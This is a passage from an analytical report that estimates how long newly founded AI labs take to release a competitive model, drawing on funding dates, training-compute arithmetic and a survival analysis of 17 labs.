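The deal is much weaker evidence about what SSI has built. Nvidia said it had invested after a rare look at the company's research, but Nvidia also sells SSI its chips and now owns part of it. SiliconANGLE reported that Nvidia said SSI had reached significant research milestones, but the joint announcement mentions none. In it, Sutskever says SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up", which suggests that the biggest training runs had yet to begin.

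SSI had released no model, product or paper by 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026). That was 28.8 months after its first signal and about 26 months after its scale signal. Anthropic, the slowest of the labs with a firm lead time, took 26.4 months.

### The August 2026 rumours

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, many people expected SSI to release its first model. In early August, Gavin Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to release it that month. Baker might well have known, since he founded the investment firm Atreides Management, which is an investor in SSI.

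On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He did not say whose model it was. Later that day the AI commentator Andrew Curran shared an unverified rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. The next morning the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 connected both posts to SSI in *Ilya新模型要来了* ("Ilya's new model is coming", 2026).

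By that evening, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) had reported that Baker expected a launch by early the following week. It also quoted a Toronto researcher who had tried a model from an anonymous company and said it seemed to know everything he had written in 15 years. Unnamed experts told Globes that the model probably updated its own weights while reading a document. Some of them believed that people close to Sutskever were already testing it.

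August ended without a launch, and SSI never commented.

Of the people who made these claims publicly, only Baker named SSI, so the rumour rested on one secondhand statement by an investor whose stake would gain from the excitement. It seemed to have several sources because Casado, Curran and the Toronto researcher each described an unnamed lab, and Baker's statement led readers to assume it was SSI. Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in SSI but also backs other AI labs. Globes reported that SSI's investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress.

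There were reasons for doubt at the time. SSI had promised not to release products, although Sutskever said in November 2025 that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve some gradual release. SSI had also announced a tenfold increase in computing power days before Baker spoke, and a lab that has just arranged to train much larger models is more likely to be starting a long project than finishing one.

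Forecasters disagreed about how much weight to give the claim. In August FutureSearch called it very weak evidence that SSI would soon have a frontier model, because a lab with comparatively little computing power was unlikely to match the leaders with its first release. But that month it put the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 at 38%. It lowered that estimate to 8% in the autumn and to 5% by mid-November.

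An agency that acted on the rumour would have prepared for a launch within about four weeks and then had no model to test. It still could not have ruled out that SSI had such a model, because a lab can keep a capable model private.

### Labs still without a model

Several other well-known researchers have left large companies to start labs since late 2025. The best-funded had no general-purpose model by autumn 2026:

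| Lab and founder | First signal | Months to 14 November 2026 | Funding | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta) | November 2025 | About 12 | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | Models that learn how the physical world behaves |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind) | Between late 2025 and April 2026 | 7 to 12 | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Systems that learn from their own experience |
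| Discovery Loop (Jeff Dean, formerly of Google) | August 2026 | About 3 | First round not closed at launch | Automated machine-learning research |

LeCun's plans became public before his company had a product or a funding round. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* reported in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to work on models with real-world reasoning. Ineffable's investors include the British government's Sovereign AI fund, so at least one government can observe that lab directly. Discovery Loop may not belong in the table, because FutureSearch expects it to run experiments mainly with other companies' models, though a company that automates model training might well train its own.

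Axios also described Project Prometheus and Periodic Labs. Project Prometheus, backed by Jeff Bezos, aims to improve the manufacture of cars, spacecraft and other hardware. Periodic Labs, led by the former OpenAI researcher William Fedus, aims to apply AI to science. Both may train large models, but neither set out to build a general-purpose one, so they don't belong in the table.

### Slower, or aiming at something else?

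| | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 18 October 2024 | 7 March 2025, or 9 October 2025 on a strict reading | 19 June 2024 |
| Scale signal | July 2025 | 9 October 2025 | September 2024 |
| First model | Inkling, 15 July 2026 | Beam, 16 October 2026 | None |
| Estimated lag of first model | 8 to 15 months | 9 to 15 months | None |
| Months from first signal to first model | 20.9 | 19.3 or 12.2 | More than 28.8 |
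| Months from first signal to 14 November 2026, still without a competitive model | 24.9 | 20.3 or 13.2 | 28.8 |

The new labs have been slower to release a first model. All seven labs whose first signals date from 2023 released one within about eight months, while Reflection took at least a year and Thinking Machines nearly two. Thinking Machines and Reflection took longer partly because they chose to start with models of several hundred billion parameters, which were probably closer to the frontier at release than Mistral's small first model, Mistral 7B, had been.

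These labs have also been slower to produce a competitive model, though this comparison is less certain. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek each had one after 13 to 20 months, while Thinking Machines still has none after 25. But those three are the successes of their generation. Reka and 01.AI may never have had a competitive model, and at 25 months they would have looked no better than Thinking Machines does now. A fair comparison has to include labs that failed or have not yet succeeded, which requires different statistics.

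The standard for a competitive model has also risen. Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2 met it in 2024 with ECI scores of about 131 and 128. If Inkling falls between M2.7 and K2.6, it would score between 146 and 151, at least 15 points above Grok-2, but would still be months too late to meet the current standard.

The labs' different aims explain part of the record, though how much varies by lab. They explain most of it for SSI, which said on its first day that it would release no products before safe superintelligence. AMI Labs and Ineffable are pursuing methods that might not improve scores on language benchmarks even if they worked. LeCun does not believe that language models will lead to human-level AI, and Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel. For such labs, the months without a competitive model mostly reflect how competitiveness is measured.

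Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is betting that businesses want a model they can adapt more than they want the smartest one. But Thinking Machines also trained Inkling from scratch to be good at a wide range of tasks, and charted its results against GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. A lab that cared only about customisation could have kept offering other developers' models through Tinker. Customisation is a real business plan, but with Inkling 20 points behind, it is also the obvious thing for the company to emphasise.

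This explanation does not apply to Reflection, which raised $2 billion to build open-weight models at the frontier and chose leading Chinese models as its rivals. Beam fell well short of the best of them. Reflection's late start on large-scale computing is a better explanation, since the SpaceX and Nebius deals came only three to four months before the release.

FutureSearch is more pessimistic about the whole group. Anthropic and OpenAI have far more money and computing power and are trying to automate AI research. In its view, investing billions in a newcomer makes sense only for investors who expect progress at the leading labs to slow. Its median forecasts for a frontier model are April 2031 for SSI, October 2031 for Reflection and January 2032 for Thinking Machines. For the three labs that the earlier table lists without a model, the medians range from 2036 to 2039.

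These dates forecast when the labs will meet FutureSearch's standard, which differs from the six-month test. FutureSearch requires a place among the top five models, or a credible judgement by outside experts if the lab releases nothing. A lab could be four months behind, and so pass the six-month test, but still miss the top five. The forecasts are also unstable. In August, FutureSearch's median for SSI was early 2029, about two years earlier than its later figure. Its 80% range now runs from November 2027 to July 2039.

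## What takes the time between founding and a competitive model

Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek each released a first model within about eight months of their first public signal, then took another 9 to 13 months to release a competitive one. More than half of each lead time therefore came after the first release. Labs rarely publish their schedules, but enough dates are public to give a rough range for how long most stages take.

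| Stage | Shortest measured | Longest measured | What it overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core team, data and training software | 3 to 4 months (Mistral) | About 9 months (Meta) | Obtaining chips, early experiments |
| Obtaining chips | No wait (DeepSeek, Meta) | About 8 months for a renter (Reka) | Hiring, data, software |
| Experiments | A few short runs (Reka) | No clear end at established labs | Every other stage |
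| Main run | Under 1 month (Reflection) | About 4 months (xAI) | Experiments for post-training and the next model |
| Post-training and testing | About 1 month (Reflection) | About 1.5 months (xAI) | Outside safety tests can start before training ends |

The shorter figures add up to five or six months and the longer ones to just under two years. The shorter total fits a weak first model better than a competitive one, because Mistral's figure is for a small model and Reflection's Beam was months behind the frontier.

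### Team, data and software

Mistral released Mistral 7B five months after it was founded. The company said the model took three months of work, during which it assembled its team, rebuilt its training software and designed a data-processing system, all from scratch. Mensch told Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*, that Mistral had gone from no GPUs to about 500 over four months. Both periods include the training run, so Mistral must have done much of the work in parallel. xAI built Grok-1, a much larger model, in four months, according to Zou in *xAI*.

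Hiring can be quick because the core team can be tiny. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* reports that Reka had 20 employees when it released Reka Core, with three to five of them working on pretraining. Founders from a large lab may already know that many suitable people. But they can't take their old employer's code or computers. Mistral's founders had worked on large models at DeepMind and Meta and still had to rebuild their training software.

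### Renting, building or already owning the chips

Reka lost most of its first year to a shortage of GPUs. Yi Tay, its chief scientist, left Google in April 2023, and Latent Space reports that the company was short of GPUs until December. Reka released Reka Flash about two months after the shortage ended and Reka Core about four months after. Willison (2024) also quotes Tay describing clusters that ranged from passable to "totally unusable", with failures every few hours.

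Renting has since become faster but more expensive. In May 2025, for example, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install newly delivered chips and start earning money from them, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The hourly price of renting a GPU then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause is demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing and compete with new labs for the same capacity.

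A lab that already has a cluster doesn't have to wait for chips, but it doesn't seem to produce its first model sooner. DeepSeek had High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s from the start and still took 7.5 months, about the same as xAI and Reka. This is probably because first models need few chips, so preparing data and software takes at least as long as getting the chips. Owning a cluster should matter more when a lab moves on to larger models.

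The third option is to build a data centre, which is normally the slowest. xAI's Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the fastest well-documented case:

| Date | Event | Months before Grok 3's release |
|---|---|---|
| Early May 2024 | Work starts (counting back 122 days from 2 September) | 9.5 |
| June 2024 | xAI announces the Memphis site | About 8.5 |
| July 2024 | The first chips start work | About 7 |
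| 2 September 2024 | Musk announces that the 100,000-chip cluster is online | 5.5 |
| Early January 2025 | Pretraining of Grok 3 ends | About 1.5 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI releases Grok 3, the first major model trained there | 0 |

Musk said xAI built Colossus in 122 days, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*. Hetzner also wrote that xAI chose the site only in June, but a 122-day project that ended on 2 September would have started in early May. Either work began about a month before the public heard of it, or the 122 days excludes some of the work. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips, also gave the figure of 122 days and added that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. NVIDIA said systems of this size typically take many months to years, and xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* mentions an outside estimate of 24 months.

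Few new labs could build a data centre as quickly as xAI did. xAI moved into an empty factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. It had raised $6 billion that May, and Hetzner reports that it also took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, another of Musk's companies. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. xAI finished its whole project in less time.

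Larger sites take much longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power. Colossus 2 is at the low end, with 12 months projected by xAI. The first Colossus took four months, but it needed only up to 150 megawatts when it opened, less than a sixth as much.

Building the Colossus data centre also added nothing to xAI's lead time. Grok-2 had very likely passed the six-month test in August 2024, before the full cluster was online, and Hetzner reports that xAI trained it on only about 15,000 H100s. Rented compute was enough for xAI to get near the frontier, and Colossus then helped it stay there.

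### How long the main run lasts

The formula for training compute also gives the length of a run:

seconds = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Colossus had 100,000 H100s, which have the same peak speed as the H800 but faster memory and faster connections between chips. The top of Denain and Wu's range for utilisation, 35%, is therefore the better guess here:

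3.5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35) = 1.01 × 10^7 seconds, or 117 days

That is close to the actual figure of about 123 days, counted from the opening of the full cluster to early January, when Musk announced that pretraining was complete (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*). The match is partly luck, because xAI may have started the run in July on the first chips and was doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips during the autumn. At 25% utilisation, the estimate would be 164 days, which would fit a July start.

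On the 15,000 chips that trained Grok-2, the same run would have taken 780 days, or more than two years. Grok-2 needed only a twelfth as many operations, which those chips could perform in about 67 days. By the same method, DeepSeek-V3's run took about eight weeks on 2,048 H800s. So if the cluster is large enough for the model, the main run takes only two to four months of the one-to-two-year lead time.

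Training runs for frontier models have been getting longer. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training compute at release, and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI has separately put recent large runs, such as Meta's for Llama 3, at up to 90 days. At 1.4-fold growth a year, a 90-day run would grow to almost nine months in about three years.

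Epoch AI argues that growth should stop at around that point, because a very long run locks a lab into old chips and old methods. Suppose that a lab has a fixed deadline and can choose when to start. Starting a month later costs it a month of computing, but the whole of the remaining run benefits from better chips and methods. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, the useful work done in a run of length L is proportional to:

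L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is L = 1/g, where g is the combined rate at which algorithms and chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips offer 1.35 times as much computing for the money. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40 per year, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit in about May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. *The Longest Training Run*, an earlier version of Epoch AI's analysis, set the limit at 3 months for labs that can't upgrade their hardware during a run and 1.2 years for those that can.

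*Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* tested the argument on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which is consistent with the limit. But developers did not seem to plan as the argument assumes. The average run used a type of chip that was already two and a half years old, and researchers associated with EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they gave little thought to waiting for better hardware. Epoch AI replied that the limit was still plausible as an upper bound, and that in practice developers weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of releasing late.

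The risk of releasing an outdated model probably sets a tighter limit on a new lab's training time. If the lab aims to match the best model available when training starts, and the run takes nine months, its model will be at least nine months behind at release. To pass the six-month test with this plan, the lab must finish the main run and post-training within six months, which leaves about four and a half months for the main run. A lab could train for longer if its methods were good enough to aim well beyond the current leader.

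A lab therefore can't make up for a small cluster by training for longer. Even with the full 8.6 months, a run of Grok 3's size needs about 45,000 H100s.

### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Final runs used between 10% and 23% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, with MiniMax the highest. If a lab ran all of its research jobs one after another on a single cluster, and the final run took three months, the whole program would take 13 to 31 months. Most labs released their first competitive model within that time of their first public signal, including the time before they had any chips. New labs must therefore run experiments in parallel with other work, or run fewer of them.

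A lab behind the frontier can see what has worked for others, so it should be able to spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's.

MiniMax's figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because about 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went on Hailuo 02, a video model whose cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. That is a lower bound, since Denain and Wu removed the cost of training the Hailuo models but not the cost of the research behind them. With three companies and such wide margins of error, the figures don't show that followers need fewer experiments.

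Reka is a better example of a follower that did without extensive testing on small models. A large lab normally tests its ideas on small models, then retests the best ones at progressively larger sizes. Reka couldn't afford this. Tay wrote that the team ran very few short tests before training Reka Flash, changed many things at once and relied largely on instinct. This worked, but Tay had experience from helping to lead the development of PaLM 2, one of Google's largest models, and he called some of Reka's runs fortunate. Teams that took the same risk and failed would be much harder to find.

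### Post-training and testing

Among new labs' models, Grok 3 has the clearest end date for pretraining. *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*, by Junge, also puts it in early January 2025, about six weeks before the release. Musk had hoped to release the model by December, so it came out about two months late. Reflection's reinforcement learning on Beam took four weeks, not including testing. DeepSeek released R1 only 25 days after V3, the model it builds on, but had probably started the extra training before V3 came out.

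Some testing can happen before the model is finished. Meta gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, a nearly final version of Muse Spark before its launch in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) also describes safety tests run before and after the company added its safeguards.

This stage may grow, since Reflection already spent more chip time on Beam's reinforcement learning than on its pretraining.

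### How much copying helps

New labs can build on others' work by reading published methods, hiring people who already know what works, and training on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether this can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. Many Chinese labs have about that much or less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

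Methods spread quickly. Several labs released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a new method on the first day would have to train a model with it. Epoch AI allows three months for this, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime. The leaders also read their rivals' papers, so published methods help them too.

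Staff also move in both directions, and richer labs can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for cost of living. Hiring experienced people may still save a new lab some time. Mistral and xAI, which recruited from large labs, had competitive models after 13.4 and 17.5 months, while DeepSeek, which hired mainly new graduates for its core posts, took 20.4 months. With only three labs, the difference could easily have other causes.

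Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising of the shortcuts. When DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's answers, the results depended heavily on the size of the model and on the test:

| Model | Parameters in use at a time | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (difficult science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
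| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for MATH by a factor of more than a hundred, but for GPQA by only a factor of a few. Epoch AI roughly guesses that the reduction across a broad range of abilities is also a factor of a few, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, and the company may have collected 100 billion tokens. But leading labs can keep their best models private or sell them only to chosen customers. A follower that wants strong reasoning will probably also need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

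DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence against Epoch AI's conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took 4 × 10^25. R1 came within 3 ECI points of o1 about a month later, and by those figures it used a tenth of the training compute.

This is impressive but doesn't refute the argument. The figure for o1 is speculative, and R1's covers only the model that DeepSeek released, not the experiments behind it. The timing also helped DeepSeek, because reasoning was a new technique that brought large gains for little computing, and the leaders had not yet scaled it up. Epoch AI itself says that a breakthrough of this kind could let a lab with less computing catch up.

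A lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute can match the leader's model once the compute needed for that level of capability has fallen tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of around 3 to 4 a year, which implies a delay of 20 to 25 months. Calculations that look only at catching up, and so include the benefits of distillation and better post-training, have given factors of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025, which would cut the delay to between 7 and 10 months. These higher rates vary greatly with the choice of models, and tuning to popular benchmarks probably inflates them.

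Even at the fastest of these rates, such a lab would narrowly fail the six-month test. To pass, it would need about an eighth to a quarter of the leader's training compute at the faster rates, and more than half at the slower ones. Chinese labs' best models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, which fits the faster rates better. Copying therefore greatly helps a new lab that only wants to come close to the frontier, even if Epoch AI is right that it can't replace computing power for one that wants to lead.

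### Meta's new team

Meta's case comes close to testing how long the work takes when money and chips are no obstacle. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new unit led by Alexandr Wang, after paying $14.3 billion for a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026). At the end of 2025 Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, more than OpenAI rented in total, though it used much of this to choose adverts and posts for its social networks.

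The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, between nine and ten months after the announcement. Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods and software. To test the new methods, it trained a series of small models and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given level of performance. By this measure, Meta could match Llama 4 Maverick, its main model from a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute.

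A tenfold gain in about a year is much more than the usual estimates of 3 to 4 times. Meta reported the figure itself, and Llama 4 Maverick may have been an easy model to improve on. But the gain suggests that a lab that has fallen behind can improve unusually fast by adopting methods that already work elsewhere, especially after hiring many of the people who know them.

Meta described Muse Spark as competitive in reasoning and image understanding, but acknowledged that it was behind in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. It called the model the first step on a "scaling ladder", with larger models in development. An update, Muse Spark 1.1, followed three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

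Most labs founded in 2023 released their first models at least as quickly as Meta, which took nine months. But those models were much weaker relative to the frontier, and xAI and DeepSeek needed about twice as long as Meta to release a competitive one. Because it had money and chips, Meta probably didn't have to work up slowly through several smaller models, but it still needed time to assemble a team, rebuild the software and test the methods.

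Meta also had disadvantages that a start-up doesn't. Fortune reports that the reorganisation was disruptive and that Wang and Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI team from the ground up. A small, experienced team with the same resources might produce a competitive model in less than nine months. But Meta already had data, staff and years of experience with large models, so most well-funded newcomers would probably take longer.

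## The lead times taken together, including labs that never arrived

Four labs founded since 2021 have passed the six-month test on ECI scores or other independent evidence, and a fifth, Moonshot, probably has too. The median lead time for the five is 17.5 months. At least twelve other labs started with similar aims and at least $100 million each, but none has clearly passed. If those labs are included, between a quarter and a half of new labs produce a competitive model within two years.

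### The labs that passed

| Lab | Three-month test | Six-month test | Twelve-month test | Six-month test, from scale signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Not yet | 13.4 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Moonshot AI | Unclear | 15.4 (probable) | 15.4 or less | 15.4 |
| xAI | 17.5 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek | 21.2 | 20.4 | 20.4 or less | 19.1 |
| Anthropic | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 21.5 |
| Inflection AI | Never | 15.5 or never | 15.5 or 24.0 | About 13 or never |
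| 01.AI | Never | About 19 or never | About 19 or less | About 2 or never |
| MiniMax | Not yet | 21 to 26, or not yet | About 21 | 19.5 to 24.5, or not yet |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Not yet | Not yet | 20.9 | Not yet |

All figures are in months, and the first three columns count from the first signal. The medians below exclude labs whose verdict is unclear and use the later date for Inflection's twelve-month result.

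| Test | Labs that pass | Median from first signal (range) | Median from scale signal (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 | 21.2 (17.5 to 26.4) | 20.0 (16.1 to 21.5) |
| Six months | 5 | 17.5 (13.4 to 26.4) | 16.1 (7.4 to 21.5) |
| Twelve months | 9 | 20.4 (8.2 to 26.4) | 15.4 (2 to 22) |

The median lead time from the first signal is longer under the twelve-month test than under the stricter six-month test because the looser test adds four more labs, most of them slow. For the original five labs alone, the looser test lowers the median from 17.5 to 15.4 months, cutting Mistral's lead time by five months and xAI's by nine.

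The twelve-month figures are also the least reliable. GPT-4 led for so long that, until March 2024, any model that beat GPT-3.5 passed the twelve-month test. DeepSeek, Moonshot and 01.AI each released a model in late 2023 that either scored close to GPT-3.5 or has no score. If all three models were slightly better than GPT-3.5, the twelve-month median would drop to between eight and nine months.

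Thinking Machines is in the table because its first model, Inkling, has a score. Epoch AI puts it at 148.7, a level GPT-5 had reached 11.2 months earlier. The confidence interval for that lag is 8 to 15 months, so Inkling clearly fails the six-month test. Its 11.2-month estimate narrowly passes the twelve-month one. Reflection's Beam, which was slightly better than Inkling but came out three months later, was probably 11 to 14 months behind, so it could pass or fail the twelve-month test.

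One of the doubts about Mistral Large 2 is weaker in the same data, because Epoch AI now scores OpenAI's early previews of GPT-4 Turbo at 126.0, 1.5 points below Mistral's model.

DeepSeek's lead time depends only slightly on the choice of index. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found DeepSeek-V3 to be 9.8 months behind, about level with Claude 3 Opus. V3 would then clearly not qualify as competitive, but counting R1 as DeepSeek's first competitive model instead would add less than a month to the lead time.

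Timing may have helped DeepSeek and Moonshot, which passed within four weeks of each other. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

### Why the successes alone mislead

Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, and says investors cite them when deciding whether to fund the next one. These two successes don't show how often new teams succeed, because nobody cites the ones that failed. Radical Ventures expects most of the new labs not to reach the frontier.

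The median of 17.5 months has the same defect. It measures only how long the successful labs took, but someone who has just read about a new lab needs to know whether it will produce a competitive model at all.

Leaving out unfinished labs also makes lead times look shorter, because a list of successes drawn up today includes only the fast labs from the recent generation. Reflection's first signal came in March 2025, so it could be on the list by mid-November 2026 only if it had taken 20 months or less. If it passes in 2028, it will raise the median, but until then it has no effect.

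### Who belongs in the count

A fair count needs a rule that does not depend on how a lab turned out. A lab belongs if it meets three conditions:

- Its founders started it in January 2021 or later.
- It publicly committed itself to training general-purpose models.
- It had at least $100 million behind it within two years of its first signal.

Without the time limit on funding, a lab could enter the count because a good model had helped it raise money. Reka is the main lab the limit excludes, because its second large round came just over two years after its first signal. DeepSeek qualifies without any funding round because its parent's second cluster alone cost about $140 million.

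The second condition excludes Magic and Poolside, which set out to automate programming. Radical Ventures cites both as start-ups that the leading labs leapfrogged. Reflection also began with programming but later committed to general models. Discovery Loop had not closed its first round at launch, so it doesn't qualify yet.

Investors' tallies are useful for finding names to check against these conditions, but not as evidence of how labs perform. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 new labs that raised $40 billion in three years. It has invested in several of them, including Reka and Periodic Labs, and its article ends by inviting founders to get in touch. The tally also extends well beyond developers of general-purpose models. Its list of seven companies outside the United States that have raised $1 billion or more since the start of 2025 includes Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs,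 and Wayve and Waabi, which develop self-driving vehicles.

Software compiled Keenable's *27 AI labs founded since 2021 raised about $54.66B* (2026) from the web. It lists $20 billion raised by xAI and $42.25 billion by the top five labs, which leaves $22.25 billion for Anthropic, SSI, Thinking Machines and Reflection combined. That is hard to reconcile with Radical Ventures' figure of nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs, since Anthropic is one of the largest.

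### Labs that stopped, sold up or changed course

Inflection and 01.AI gave up training large models in March 2024 and January 2025. Four other labs that qualify also left the race.

**Light Years Beyond** lasted the shortest time. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of Meituan, announced on 13 February 2023 that he would invest $50 million of his own money to build a Chinese OpenAI, and other investors soon added much more. He fell ill, and on 29 June, four and a half months after the announcement, Meituan agreed to buy the company.

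**Adept**, founded by former OpenAI and Google researchers, introduced itself on 26 April 2022 and raised $415 million within a year to build general models that could operate software. It released only small models. On 28 June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team, and Adept stopped trying to build frontier models.

**Character.AI** opened a chatbot built on its own model to the public in September 2022 and raised $150 million in March 2023. Google rehired its two founders in August 2024, and the company then relied increasingly on other developers' models. It never published test results that would allow a comparison with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so this report counts it among the labs that never arrived.

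**Baichuan** announced itself on 10 April 2023, released a weak first model that June, and had raised $300 million by October. Its second generation reached 103 on the ECI, 16 points below GPT-3.5. By April 2025 its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, had narrowed the company's work to medicine.

With these four, the count comes to 17 labs:

| Status on 14 November 2026 | Labs |
|---|---|
| Passed the six-month test | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, xAI |
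| Unclear | Inflection, 01.AI, MiniMax |
| Left the race without passing | Adept, Baichuan, Character.AI, Light Years Beyond |
| Still trying | AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection, SSI, Thinking Machines |

### Estimating the share that arrives

Dividing five arrivals by 17 labs gives 29%, but this treats Ineffable, which had existed publicly for a year at most, as if it had failed. Leaving out all the unfinished labs would throw away the information that SSI has gone almost 29 months without a competitive model. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, avoids both mistakes. It counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has observed it and no longer:

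S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

S(t) is the estimated share of labs that have not arrived t months after their first signal. The product has one factor for each time up to t at which a lab arrived. At each of these times, dᵢ is the number of labs that arrived and nᵢ is the number still in the count just before. For example, if one of 15 labs still in the count arrives, the estimated share is multiplied by 14/15.

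Labs that are still trying count only up to their present age. AMI Labs and Ineffable are both younger than 13.4 months, the age at the earliest arrival, so they don't affect the result yet.

Labs that stopped or sold up stay in the count as labs that have not arrived. The usual method would drop Adept from the count at 26 months, when Amazon hired its team. That would mean assuming Adept still had the same chance of arriving as the labs that carried on, when it had almost none.

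If the three unclear labs also count as not having arrived, the calculation runs as follows:

| Months since first signal | Lab that arrived | Labs still in the count | Factor | Share not arrived, S(t) | Share arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 | Mistral | 15 | 14/15 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 15.4 | Moonshot | 14 | 13/14 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 17.5 | xAI | 13 | 12/13 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 20.4 | DeepSeek | 11 | 10/11 | 0.73 | 27% |
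| 26.4 | Anthropic | 9 | 8/9 | 0.65 | 35% |

The number of labs still counted falls by two between xAI and DeepSeek because xAI has arrived and Reflection, which has not, is only 20.3 months old. Thinking Machines drops out before Anthropic's arrival because it is younger than Anthropic was when it arrived.

The more generous reading counts Inflection, 01.AI and MiniMax as having arrived with their earliest candidates, at 15.5, 19 and 21 months:

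| | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear labs did not arrive | 0% | 27% (11 to 57%) | 35% (16 to 66%) |
| Unclear labs arrived | 0% | 48% (26 to 75%) | 57% (33 to 83%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Even on the generous reading, more than 40% of labs have no competitive model three years after their first signal.

How labs that left the race are counted affects the estimates almost as much as the unclear verdicts do. If those labs had been removed from the count on the day they stopped, only three labs would have remained when Anthropic arrived at 26.4 months. Its arrival would have cut the estimated share of labs still without a competitive model by a third, and the stricter three-year estimate would have been 53% instead of 35%.

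### How much 17 labs can support

The true share of well-funded labs that arrive within three years could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to five sixths, given the statistical error and the unclear verdicts. That range rules out nearly all of them arriving, or hardly any, but little else.

None of the 15 labs observed for more than a year had a competitive model within 12 months of its first public signal, but with so few labs, the true chance could still be as high as 18%. Reka might have been an exception, at 9.6 months, had it qualified.

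The results also depend on judgments about individual labs. If only ECI scores counted, Moonshot would have arrived at 27.6 months with Kimi K2.5, and the stricter two-year share would fall from 27% to 21%. The three-year share would hardly change.

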